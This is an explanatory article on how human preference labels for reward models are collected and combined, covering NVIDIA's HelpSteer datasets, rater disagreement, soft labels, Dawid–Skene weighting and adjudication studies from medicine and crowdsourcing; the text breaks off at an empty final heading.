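HelpSteer2 produced good reward models. NVIDIA trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. Its Chat-Hard section tests whether a reward model can distinguish a good response from a better one.

| Training data | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard |
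|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 80.3% |
| Open Assistant, labelled by volunteers | 79.1% | 59.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 54.6% |
| First HelpSteer | 66.1% | 59.7% |

HelpSteer2 achieved this with about 10,000 pairs of responses, compared with about 160,000 in HH-RLHF. But the datasets differ in much more than how they settle disputes.

One difference is that HH-RLHF records only which response a rater chose, whereas HelpSteer2 has a score for each of five qualities. Wang and colleagues argue that this helps a reward model avoid mistaking length for quality, because it learns to predict verbosity separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports later experiments that suggest the effect is small. With the same prompts and responses, a reward model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, and one trained in the standard way on comparisons reached 91.5%. The rating format is therefore unlikely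 to explain most of HelpSteer2's 15-point lead over HH-RLHF.

The responses are a more serious confound. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and its responses came from much weaker models. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) took all its responses from one 43-billion-parameter model, and they averaged about 500 characters. HelpSteer2's responses came from several generations of models and some human writers, and averaged about 1,500 characters. Training on HelpSteer2 therefore exposes a reward model to more of the kind of text that appears in a modern test.

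The first HelpSteer used the same five qualities and the same scale, so format can't explain why it did 22.7 points worse. The reviews can't explain it either, because Scale AI had already reviewed each of its labels at least twice. Its raters had also taken a training course and passed a test on 35 responses. HelpSteer2 differed in the number of raters, in its prompts and responses, and in having raters score two responses to the same prompt one after the other. The outlier rule may have helped, but this comparison can't show by how much.

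Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Diverging Preferences*, using the HelpSteer2 labels from before filtering. They trained smaller reward models on either the majority's choice or every rater's label as a separate record. When trained on comparisons, the models predicted held-back labels correctly 68.3% of the time with majority labels and 67.8% with all labels. When trained on scores, the figures were 66.9% and 67.5%. With 500 test items, differences this small could easily be chance. A majority vote isn't quite the same as NVIDIA's rule, but these results don't suggest that discarding minority labels makes a reward model more accurate.

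### What HelpSteer3 kept and changed

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger dataset of 40,476 comparisons, for which NVIDIA used almost the same rule. Each comparison again had three to five raters. The team kept the three labels closest to each other and dropped the item if these were more than 2 points apart. It also dropped any item that even one rater marked as having no valid response, whereas for HelpSteer2-Preference it had only ignored such votes.

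The main change was in the raters. They numbered more than 6,400, came from 77 countries and regions, and included people with relevant degrees for science questions, software engineers for code, and fluent speakers for 13 languages other than English. Scale AI supplied most of them, and the company Translated supplied those for the multilingual items. Raters could search the web but not use language models.

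Weighted kappa after filtering was 0.890 overall, with 0.896 for general questions and 0.857 for multilingual ones. The standard deviation of the final preferences was 2.04 for general items and 1.70 for multilingual ones. These figures imply that the average squared distance between two kept labels was about 0.9 in both groups, so the multilingual raters were no further apart. Kappa was lower for the multilingual items because their ratings clustered around zero, which leaves less disagreement to expect by chance. Scale AI's raters more often called one response clearly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more evenly matched responses.

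By 2025, the team no longer trusted RewardBench, partly because the correct and incorrect answers to its mathematics problems were formatted differently. It moved to two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and trained reward models from the same Llama 3.3 model on different data:

| Training data | Kappa | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
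| HelpSteer3, general | 0.896 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| HelpSteer3, code | 0.897 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer3, all English subsets | – | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.878 | 77.3% | 68.6% |

Kappa after filtering is a poor guide to which data will train a better reward model. On RM-Bench, the subset with the lowest kappa produced the best model and the subset with the highest kappa produced the worst. The order is reversed on JudgeBench, though the gaps are smaller. General questions alone gave almost the same RM-Bench score as HelpSteer2-Preference, although there were twice as many of them, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the new kinds of data.

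### What the 2026 audit of preference strength can show

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether strong preferences in HelpSteer3 are more repeatable than weak ones. They set aside one rater's label. If the remaining raters all preferred the same response, the researchers averaged the strength of those raters' labels, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and checked whether the rater they had set aside also preferred it.

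| Average strength of the other labels | Labels set aside | Same response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

NVIDIA's filter guarantees the two figures of 100%. If two raters prefer the same response with an average strength above 1.5, at least one of them gave it a 2 or a 3. A third rater who preferred the other response would have given −1 or lower, which is at least 3 points away, so NVIDIA would have dropped the item.

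The filter allows only one kind of disagreement about direction, in which two raters slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. The audit's totals fit this exactly, with 118 disagreements among 7,165 labels on 2,467 items. Each split item supplies one usable test, because setting aside either of the two matching labels leaves two that conflict. The other 2,349 items supply three each, for a total of 118 + 3 × 2,349 = 7,165.

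Khorasani and colleagues warn that their result doesn't imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3. A real test of preference strength would require the labels NVIDIA removed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* provides separate evidence that strength is useful in training. Giving a "much better" label three times the weight of a "slightly better" one raised a reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%.

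### Why outliers may be right

NVIDIA's filter treats a label far from the others as probable noise, although the team acknowledged that personal preference can also cause large differences. *Diverging Preferences*, which several members of the HelpSteer team co-wrote, argues that personal preference is the more common cause.

Zhang and colleagues studied the unfiltered HelpSteer2 labels and MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. They counted a pair as *diverging* if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs diverged. Weighted kappa for the preferences implied by HelpSteer2's unfiltered helpfulness scores was 0.389, far below the 0.791 NVIDIA reported for the filtered scores. (The two figures aren't strictly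 comparable, because the difference between two scores is noisier than either score.)

The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, then three of them classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | How to interpret the request | 20% | 22% |
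| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

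In one pair from MultiPref, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other is a 53-word answer that it depends on the person. A rater who wants advice and one who wants a quick answer can reasonably disagree. In a HelpSteer2 example, a user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes the server, and the other starts acting like one.

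Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. Their classification makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because it describes how the responses differ and has no category for careless raters. If a rater clicked on the wrong necklace response, the researchers would probably still attribute the disagreement to length. The "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently, so it doesn't measure carelessness either. That class accounts for 24% of the 50 HelpSteer2 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6.

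### What reward models do with contested pairs

When raters are split over two responses, a reward model should ideally give them similar scores, or at least show less certainty about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models do neither very well. One model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores rated the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, and 0.86 points apart when most called it a tie. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34 points, much closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties. A language model trained with such a reward model is rewarded almost as much for picking a side on a divisive question as on a settled one.

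Part of the problem is that a single score can't show whether raters disagreed. A response averages 2 out of 4 whether everybody gives it 2 or half give it 0 and half give it 4. The researchers therefore trained *distributional* reward models, which predict either an average and a spread or the probability of each possible score.

They tested whether each model could tell strongly contested pairs from agreed ones, using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On HelpSteer2, single-score models reached 0.48–0.49, even when trained on every rater's label. A model that predicted an average score and a spread reached 0.58 and predicted raters' choices as accurately as the single-score models. The model that predicted the probability of each score reached 0.65, but it predicted raters' choices with 65.9%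 accuracy, about two points below the best single-score model. Even this model would often miss contested pairs, so it is a weak substitute for asking several people.

### One label, a vote share or separate labels

Suppose three of five raters prefer A and two prefer B. A developer could store this result in three ways:

| What the developer stores | Record | Probability of A that training aims for |
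|---|---|---|
| One final label | A | 100% |
| A vote share | 60% for A | 60% |
| Separate labels | A, A, A, B, B | 60%, if the model ignores who gave each label |

With one final label, training can always reduce the error on this item by moving the two rewards further apart. With a vote share, the training error is:

−0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

Here p is the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A. The error is smallest at p = 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. A larger gap increases the error. Keeping each label as a separate record gives the same average error, because three-fifths of the records favour A.

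Vote shares used as training targets are usually called *soft labels*. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that developers should train models on the distribution of people's answers because models already express their predictions as probabilities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies the idea to HelpSteer2 by converting individual preferences into vote shares. A vote for "slightly better" then counts as much as one for "much better", so this version keeps the split between raters but discards the strength of their preferences.

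Vote shares are unreliable when there are few votes. If 60% of potential raters prefer A, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, so the recorded share will be 0% or 100%. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) studied this problem on CIFAR-10H, a set of small images that many people have labelled. Training on individual votes worked better than training on the vote share when there were only a few votes per image, but the two methods performed equally well with the full set of votes. The result may not carry over to reward models, but HelpSteer has only three to five raters per item, so the choice of method could matter there.

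Results on text are mixed. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, training on soft labels instead of majority labels raised the share of implicit cases the model found from 60.8% to 70.6%. Raters disagreed most on these cases, and the majority vote had often marked them as containing no such argument. The two models also had different training objectives, so the soft labels may not explain the whole gain. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels and separate labels changed which comments the models got right more than they changed how closely the models matched the raters overall.

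If separate labels identify the rater, a model can also learn to predict each person's labels. The Arabic study did this by giving each rater their own output in the model. That would be difficult with HelpSteer2, where roughly 1,000 people supplied about 64,000 of the scores that survived filtering, an average of about 64 each. In HelpSteer3, the average is only about 19 comparisons per rater. To model individuals, a project would need fewer raters who each label many more items.

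Once a developer has paid for separate labels, storing them costs almost nothing, and anyone can later turn them into a vote share or a final label. NVIDIA originally released only combined scores for HelpSteer2, but its team kept the individual labels, including those on dropped items, so Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements.

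## Anaesthetists and eye doctors: weighting raters or settling disputes by discussion

NVIDIA dropped outlying labels regardless of who gave them. A project can instead estimate each rater's reliability and weight their labels accordingly, or have the raters discuss the item until they agree. Some of the clearest evidence on both approaches comes from doctors.

### Estimating error rates without the answers

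Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. In their data, five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients due for surgery and rated the patient's health on a four-point scale. One of them did this three times, several weeks apart.

The method describes each rater with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely the rater is to report each category when a given category is true. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reanalysed the data and estimated this matrix for one of the anaesthetists:

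| True category | Reports 1 | Reports 2 | Reports 3 | Reports 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 17% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 7% | 58% | 31% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 62% | 21% |
| 4 | 12% | 11% | 12% | 65% |

This anaesthetist often rated patients one category too high. Category 2 was also nearly three times as common as category 3, so when this person reported a 3, the patient was more likely to be a 2 (about 53%) than a 3 (about 37%). A majority vote would still count that report as a 3.

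Pullin and colleagues also analysed the work of five dentists who looked for tooth decay on X-rays. One dentist found an estimated 91% of the decayed teeth but called 31% of the healthy ones decayed. The other four found only 41–71% of the decayed teeth but called just 1–10% of the healthy ones decayed. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference, which in safety labelling would separate a strict rater from a lenient one.

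### One round with three raters

Estimating the matrices requires the true labels, and vice versa. Dawid and Skene therefore start from a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternate between estimating the matrices and re-estimating the labels. This procedure is called *expectation–maximisation*, or EM.

The first step estimates the true label of each item from the current matrices. With three raters, the probability that t is the true answer is proportional to:

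π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × C₃(t, y₃)

Here π(t) is how common answer t is, y₁ is the label that rater 1 gave, and C₁(t, y₁) is the probability that rater 1 gives that label when t is true.

The second step re-estimates the matrices from those probabilities:

C₁(t, k) = (expected number of items where t is true and rater 1 said k) / (expected number of items rater 1 labelled where t is true)

Suppose three raters judge the same ten comparisons. Each rater has one accuracy figure instead of a full matrix, and A and B are equally common, which keeps the arithmetic short.

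| Who disagreed with the other two | Comparisons | Chance that the majority is right, after the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 98% |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 90% |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 90% |
| Rater 1 | 1 | 38% |

If the majority is always right, rater 1 has an accuracy of 90% and the other two have 70%. Those are the starting values. On the last comparison, rater 1 chose A and the others chose B:

if A is right: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081

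if B is right: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049

The probability of A is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or 62%, so rater 1 outvotes the other two.

In the second step, each rater's new accuracy is the average probability that their answers were right. For rater 2, this is:

(3 × 0.98 + 3 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.38) / 10 = 0.63

Rater 3 also falls to 63%, while rater 1 stays at about 90%. With these figures, the next round raises the probability of A on the disputed comparison to 75%.

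Whether one good rater outvotes two weaker ones depends on each rater's odds of being right, a / (1 − a), where a is the probability that the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Two raters who are each right 75% of the time have odds of 3 to 1 each, which multiply to 9 to 1, so they tie with the 90% rater. If both are right less often than that, the 90% rater outvotes them, and if both are right more often, they win.

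If the three raters really were right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right on 87% of comparisons. The weighted vote would always follow rater 1, so it would be right on 90%.

### Why three raters are enough

The method works without reference labels because accurate raters agree with each other more often. For two-way items with independent errors, the earlier formula for agreement can be rearranged as:

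2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

Over many comparisons, rater 1 would agree with each of the others 66% of the time, and the others would agree with each other 58% of the time. The left-hand sides are then 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. Multiplying the two that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.9. Two raters have only one agreement rate between them, which isn't enough to work out two unknown accuracies.

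Ten comparisons are far too few for this. If the rounds in the example continue, rater 1's estimated accuracy slowly climbs to 100%, and the method treats all of rater 1's answers as correct. The EM procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", is sure only to reach estimates that fit the data well. Pullin and colleagues note that it often produces error rates of exactly zero, including in the 1979 paper, and that these are rarely plausible.

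They prefer to average over all the error rates that are reasonably consistent with the data. For one patient, the best-fitting set of error rates gave a 98% probability of category 2, while averaging gave 62%. Under this more cautious method, only about five of the 45 patients remained in serious doubt.

How much the weighting helps depends on how the raters differ. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre raters, with three labels per item. Majority vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 88.7%. In another simulation, where two raters were adversarial and errors depended on the true category, majority vote recovered 79.4% and Dawid–Skene 88.1%. A simpler scheme with one weight per rater did no better than majority vote in either case, so the gain came from estimating which errors each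 rater makes. Real raters, however, may not satisfy the method's assumptions.

### Overlap, independent errors and a single truth

Dawid–Skene needs items that more than one rater has labelled. In a dataset such as HH-RLHF, with one label per comparison, raters can't be checked against each other, and a careful rater can produce the same pattern of choices as a careless one. OpenAI could in principle have used its shared pools to estimate each rater's accuracy, but the estimates would not have corrected labels outside the pools. If a rater is right 70% of the time and the correct answer is equally often A or B, the best guess on an item that only they have labelled is still their own answer, with 70% confidence.

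Reference labels can help when few raters label the same items, because a team can count each rater's errors on them directly. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes Dawid–Skene as a way to approximate this count without reference labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labels what can be seen and heard in video clips, combined reference labels with Dawid–Skene. It fixed the answers on a trusted subset and used them to set each crowd worker's starting error rates. The project's own experts had no record on that subset, so it initially credited them with the equivalent of about 50 correct answers.

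The raters' errors must also be *independent* once the truth is known. Suppose rater 1 is right 90% of the time, while raters 2 and 3 are right 70% of the time but share a misconception and always give the same answer. Each of them agrees with rater 1 on 66% of items. The calculation above would then estimate the two weaker raters' accuracy at 100% and the best rater's at 66%.

Hard items can create the same kind of dependence, because many raters get them wrong together. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses Dawid–Skene as a baseline, alongside GLAD, a later method that estimates each item's difficulty as well as each rater's ability.

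Finally, each item must have one true answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes projects that treat raters' judgments as evidence about an objective matter. In one, DeepMind asked raters whether a response broke a rule such as "Do not offer financial advice". That question usually has a right answer, unlike the question of which of two good gift suggestions is better.

The method can go badly wrong when raters have different tastes. Suppose two raters always prefer the shorter of two good answers and a third always prefers the longer. The method would estimate that the third rater is almost always wrong, and would then count their vote for a long answer as evidence for the short one, because reliably wrong votes also indicate which answer is right.

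*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes weighting raters differently, by how consistent they are with themselves. A rater would score well if they gave the same answer on another day, with the question reworded, or with the responses in reverse order. This would protect a steady minority view and reduce the influence of people who answer at random. However, it would also reward a lazy rater who always picked the longer response.

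### The method applied to preferences

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to MultiPref, where 227 raters had judged 10,461 comparisons, and to the unfiltered HelpSteer2 labels. For each comparison, the true answer could be that the first response was better, the second was better, or the two were tied. The researchers trained on the most probable answer, dropped the probable ties, and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed.

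When the method replaced giving every rater an equal vote, the share of comparisons classified as ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2.

The table shows win rates for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on MultiPref with DPO, against older GPT-4 models on two sets of prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 score is adjusted for length.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
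|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, low-confidence labels removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Equal votes, more weight where raters agree | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Dawid–Skene labels, more weight where raters agree | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the new labels. The full method improved 32 of 36 results across two datasets, two base models, three training methods and three scores, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant.

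It is less clear that the gain came from knowing the raters' reliability. Dawid–Skene found more ties, which left about 7,400 MultiPref comparisons for training instead of 9,200, and removing contested comparisons may help regardless of who rated them. Huang and colleagues tested one alternative filter, which removed labels whose raters said they were unsure or guessing. It removed only 4% of the labels but produced about half of the full gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth of it on AlpacaEval 2. A better control would drop as many comparisons as Dawid–Skene did, choosing those with the closest votes.

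The researchers also report that their method cut training time by about 19%, which they attribute partly to cleaner data. But the number of comparisons fell by 19% too, which is enough to explain the shorter training time.

A more basic problem with the HelpSteer2 experiment is that the dataset doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues therefore treated each position in the list of labels as one person, which gave them six "raters", each a mixture of many people. They argue that the positions still carry information, because scores in the first three are higher and less variable, while scores in the fourth and fifth differ more between the two responses.

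NVIDIA's escalation rule is a simpler explanation, since the fourth and fifth raters usually joined only when the first three disagreed. If the released labels are listed in the order the raters joined, the later positions look different because they contain harder items. The better results on HelpSteer2 are therefore poor evidence that the method can identify reliable people.

Huang and colleagues say they don't intend to force a single correct answer on each comparison, but their equations assume one exists. One of their examples of low consensus is a request for good ways to keep food warm. They tested the models trained on the inferred labels and did not ask new raters whether the labels were right.

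### How eye specialists changed their minds

Weighting uses only the labels that raters have already given. In a discussion, one rater can point out something the others have missed.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied this with photographs of the retina. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Three retina specialists first graded the photographs independently. They then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until all three accepted one grade.

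Krause and colleagues compared this consensus with the majority of the specialists' original grades on 1,813 images:

| Consensus grade | Images | Majority had graded lower | Majority had graded higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | – | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 1 | – |

Discussion changed the grade of 113 images, or 6%, and made 97 of those grades more severe. The majority had missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease (11.9%) and almost half of the mild ones. Despite these misses, the majority and the consensus matched on 94% of images, with a weighted kappa of 0.91, because most of the eyes were healthy and easy to grade.

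Individually, the specialists found 74–82% of the moderate or worse cases. If they missed cases independently, a majority of three would find about 87%, close to the 88% observed. A majority of five specialists of the same quality would find about 92%, so adding specialists to the vote could also have given part of the benefit of discussion. But adding three general ophthalmologists did not help. The six-person majority missed 32 cases, perhaps partly because a panel of six can tie.

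The specialists also missed disease often but rarely reported it where the consensus found none, with false alarms on less than 1% of images. If only one of the three specialists saw moderate disease, that specialist would be right between a third and a half of the time, depending on who it was, given their error rates and how common the disease was. Majority vote would discard that report, whereas Dawid–Skene would mark the image as doubtful. A team that could discuss only some of its disputes would do well to start with such images.

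A retina specialist examined 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus, to find out why. The most common cause, at 36%, was an overlooked microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In 20%, the cause was an artefact such as dust on the lens, which the majority had usually mistaken for disease. In 16%, the graders had disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed, which can decide whether a case is mild or moderate.

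Some changes were made for reasons other than oversight. The specialists found that the official definitions left grey areas, such as where moderate disease becomes severe, and they gradually agreed on more precise boundaries. The rule for macular oedema, a related condition, concerns deposits within a certain distance of the centre of the retina, and the specialists discovered that some of them had been using twice the correct distance. A vote would have combined their labels without revealing that they were applying different rules.

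The same three specialists produced both sets of grades, so the consensus is not an independent check on their judgement. They changed their minds on the 25 missed cases, and no further examination of the patients confirmed that they were right to do so.

### What the adjudicated images did for a model

Google researchers had previously trained a model to detect retinopathy, and Krause and colleagues built an improved version. They trained it on about 1.67 million images without adjudication and used 3,737 adjudicated images to choose its settings. They then measured how well it distinguished moderate or worse disease from the rest, using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

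| Model | Tested on majority grades | Tested on consensus grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Krause and colleagues conclude that adjudicating a small set of images, equal to 0.22% of the training data, allowed a substantial improvement. But the new model also used sharper images, more training data and a newer design, and it combined ten separately trained networks. They did not compare it with an otherwise identical model tuned on majority grades, so it is unclear how much the adjudicated images contributed.

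There is better evidence that adjudicated labels make a more informative test. When the researchers increased the image resolution, the model's score for detecting mild or worse disease rose by only about 0.01 on the majority grades, but from 0.952 to 0.984 on the consensus grades. A sharper image helps a model find tiny microaneurysms, but if the graders missed them, finding them counts as an error. A developer who relied on the majority grades might have concluded that sharper images barely helped.

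### Crowd workers who argue in pairs

Live sessions with three specialists are expensive. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) tried something similar with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker completed paid training, passed a quiz and answered the questions alone. The system then paired workers who had given different answers and opened a chat window for them. They could argue for as long as they liked, and either could leave without agreeing.

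In one task, workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The rules are subtle. For example, workers could assume that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city. On 23 difficult sentences chosen by Chen and colleagues, discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. In a cheaper alternative, workers read one argument somebody else had written for the opposite answer and could then reconsider. This raised accuracy by 6.8 points.

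A discussion took a worker 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds to read an argument and reconsider. Each worker received 50 cents per discussion, so a two-person discussion cost as much as 20 simple labels at 5 cents each. The 147 discussions cost about $6.40 per sentence.

Twenty more labels might not have helped. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on similar questions in which both majority vote and EM levelled off at about 65% accuracy as the researchers added labels. When most workers make the same mistake, extra votes only reinforce it, and EM has the same problem. In a discussion, though, one person who knows the rule can persuade the others.

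The second task was a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers. In the training example, workers had to choose which of "business", "card" and "knot" was related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", since a business is a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed. Average accuracy among 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

This doesn't show that discussion beats voting on such puzzles. If two-thirds of the workers are right and the rest are spread over several wrong answers, the most popular answer will usually be correct. Discussion's advantage over voting is clearer for the sentences, where the majority was often wrong, although the 65% comes from another experiment.

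Chen and colleagues don't recommend discussion for most training data, because they think buying more noisy data may be better. They would reserve discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. Krause and colleagues used their specialists' time in much the same way.

### Persuasion or deference

People may also change their answers because someone is senior, confident or persistent. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, but high agreement can come from deference as well as persuasion, since a group that always gave in to one member would agree on 100%.

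Suppose a senior rater is right 90% of the time and two junior raters are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote would be right about 93% of the time, but if the juniors always defer to the senior, the group will be right only 90% of the time. By the earlier calculation, one person with 90% accuracy should overrule two colleagues only if those colleagues are each right less than 75% of the time. When juniors defer, the senior overrules them without anyone having measured how accurate each rater is.

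It also distorts the record of who makes mistakes. If a project scores an equally good junior against the senior's answers, and the two err independently, they will agree on only 82% of items with two possible answers, so the junior will appear to be wrong nearly twice as often as they are.

In the retinal study, one specialist's original grades matched the final consensus with a weighted kappa of 0.91, as high as the majority's, while the other two had 0.80 and 0.82. That specialist may have been better at seeing disease or more persuasive in the meeting. Comparing the three specialists' original grades with those of an outside panel could help distinguish these explanations, because the panel would not have been swayed by the discussion.

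Cicero gives stronger evidence that people yielded to good arguments, because the answers were known and accuracy rose. If workers had simply given in to the more forceful partner, accuracy probably wouldn't have risen so much. Chen and colleagues also read the discussion transcripts. In the sentence task, they attributed 79% of the changed answers to a convincing argument, 18% to learning the rules and 3% to agreeing on what a term in the question meant. For the puzzles, the shares were 55%, 17% and 28%. A transcript can't always show whether somebody who wrote "you're right" believed it.

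The setting also discouraged deference. The crowd workers typed to each other with no supervisor in the chat, and they could leave without reaching a consensus. In the puzzle task they earned an extra 25 cents if their final answer was right, so giving in to a mistaken partner cost them money. A meeting between a contractor and a team leader who decides on the contractor's future work has none of these protections, so Cicero's results may not apply to it.

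Deference is harder to detect in preference data because there is often no right answer to check the outcome against. If the rater who dislikes being lectured persuades a colleague to choose the response with the taxi app, the final label may reflect a better reading of the instructions or only a stronger personality.

A project can still look for warning signs if it keeps the answer each rater recorded before the discussion. It can then count how often each person's first answer becomes the final one, and check whether junior raters change their answers more often when a senior colleague is present. Dawid–Skene should use these first answers too, since raters who have talked to each other no longer make independent errors. The project can also let a group report that it still disagrees.

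## Raters who judge the same item differently later

People also change their answers when nobody has tried to persuade them. *Stability* is how reliably a person repeats their own labels. The standard test, according to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), is to give raters some of the same items again after a while. The test takes time and money. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues found in a systematic review, *Consistency is Key*, that language researchers rarely report it.

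A change in the labels can have at least four causes:

| Cause | Example | What the records look like |
|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | A rater wavers between two close responses | Answers change in both directions, and overall rates stay the same |
| Fatigue | A rater misses mistakes in the third hour | Errors rise during a session and fall after a break |
| A lasting change of standard | A rater comes to dislike long responses | Answers change mostly in one direction and stay changed |
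| New raters or new material | A second vendor joins, or the models improve | Rates move, but the same people still give the same items the same labels |

Only a lasting change of standard is drift in an individual.

### Repeating a preference after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test using the kind of comparison that reward models learn from. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on details of the participant's life. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

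| First choice | Pairs repeated | Same response preferred again | Chance of following a stable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 46 | 34 (74%) | 85% |
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 17 (59%) | 71% |
| All | 75 | 51 (68%) | 80% |

The last column applies the earlier agreement formula to one person on two occasions. A rater who has a stable preference and follows it 80% of the time will choose the same response twice on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. About a third of the labels can therefore change in three days without any change in the rater's preferences.

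The scale also allowed "about the same", and the study counted a move from a preference to a tie as a change. In the main data, participants called 18% of pairs a tie. If they did so equally often on the repeats, only about ten of the 24 changes would be reversals, and the rest would involve ties. People would then have repeated their choice on about 83% of the pairs where they expressed a preference both times. That rate is consistent with someone following a stable preference about 90% of the time.

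The researchers concluded that slight preferences were too inconsistent and trained their reward model only on the strong ones, which cut their data from 673 preferences to 291. But the 15-point gap in consistency between strong and slight preferences has a 95% margin of about 22 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. Stiennon and colleagues had found that a reward model was more accurate when they kept low-confidence labels.

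Raters' own inconsistency also limits how often they agree with each other. If everybody had the same preferences and followed them 80% of the time, two raters would agree on only 68% of comparisons. OpenAI's summarisation raters agreed on 72%, so inconsistency could explain many of their disagreements. Asking both raters to judge the same items twice can test this. If each repeats their own choice 95% of the time but they agree with each other on only 72% of items, they have different tastes or read the instructions differently.

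### Easier and harder tasks to repeat

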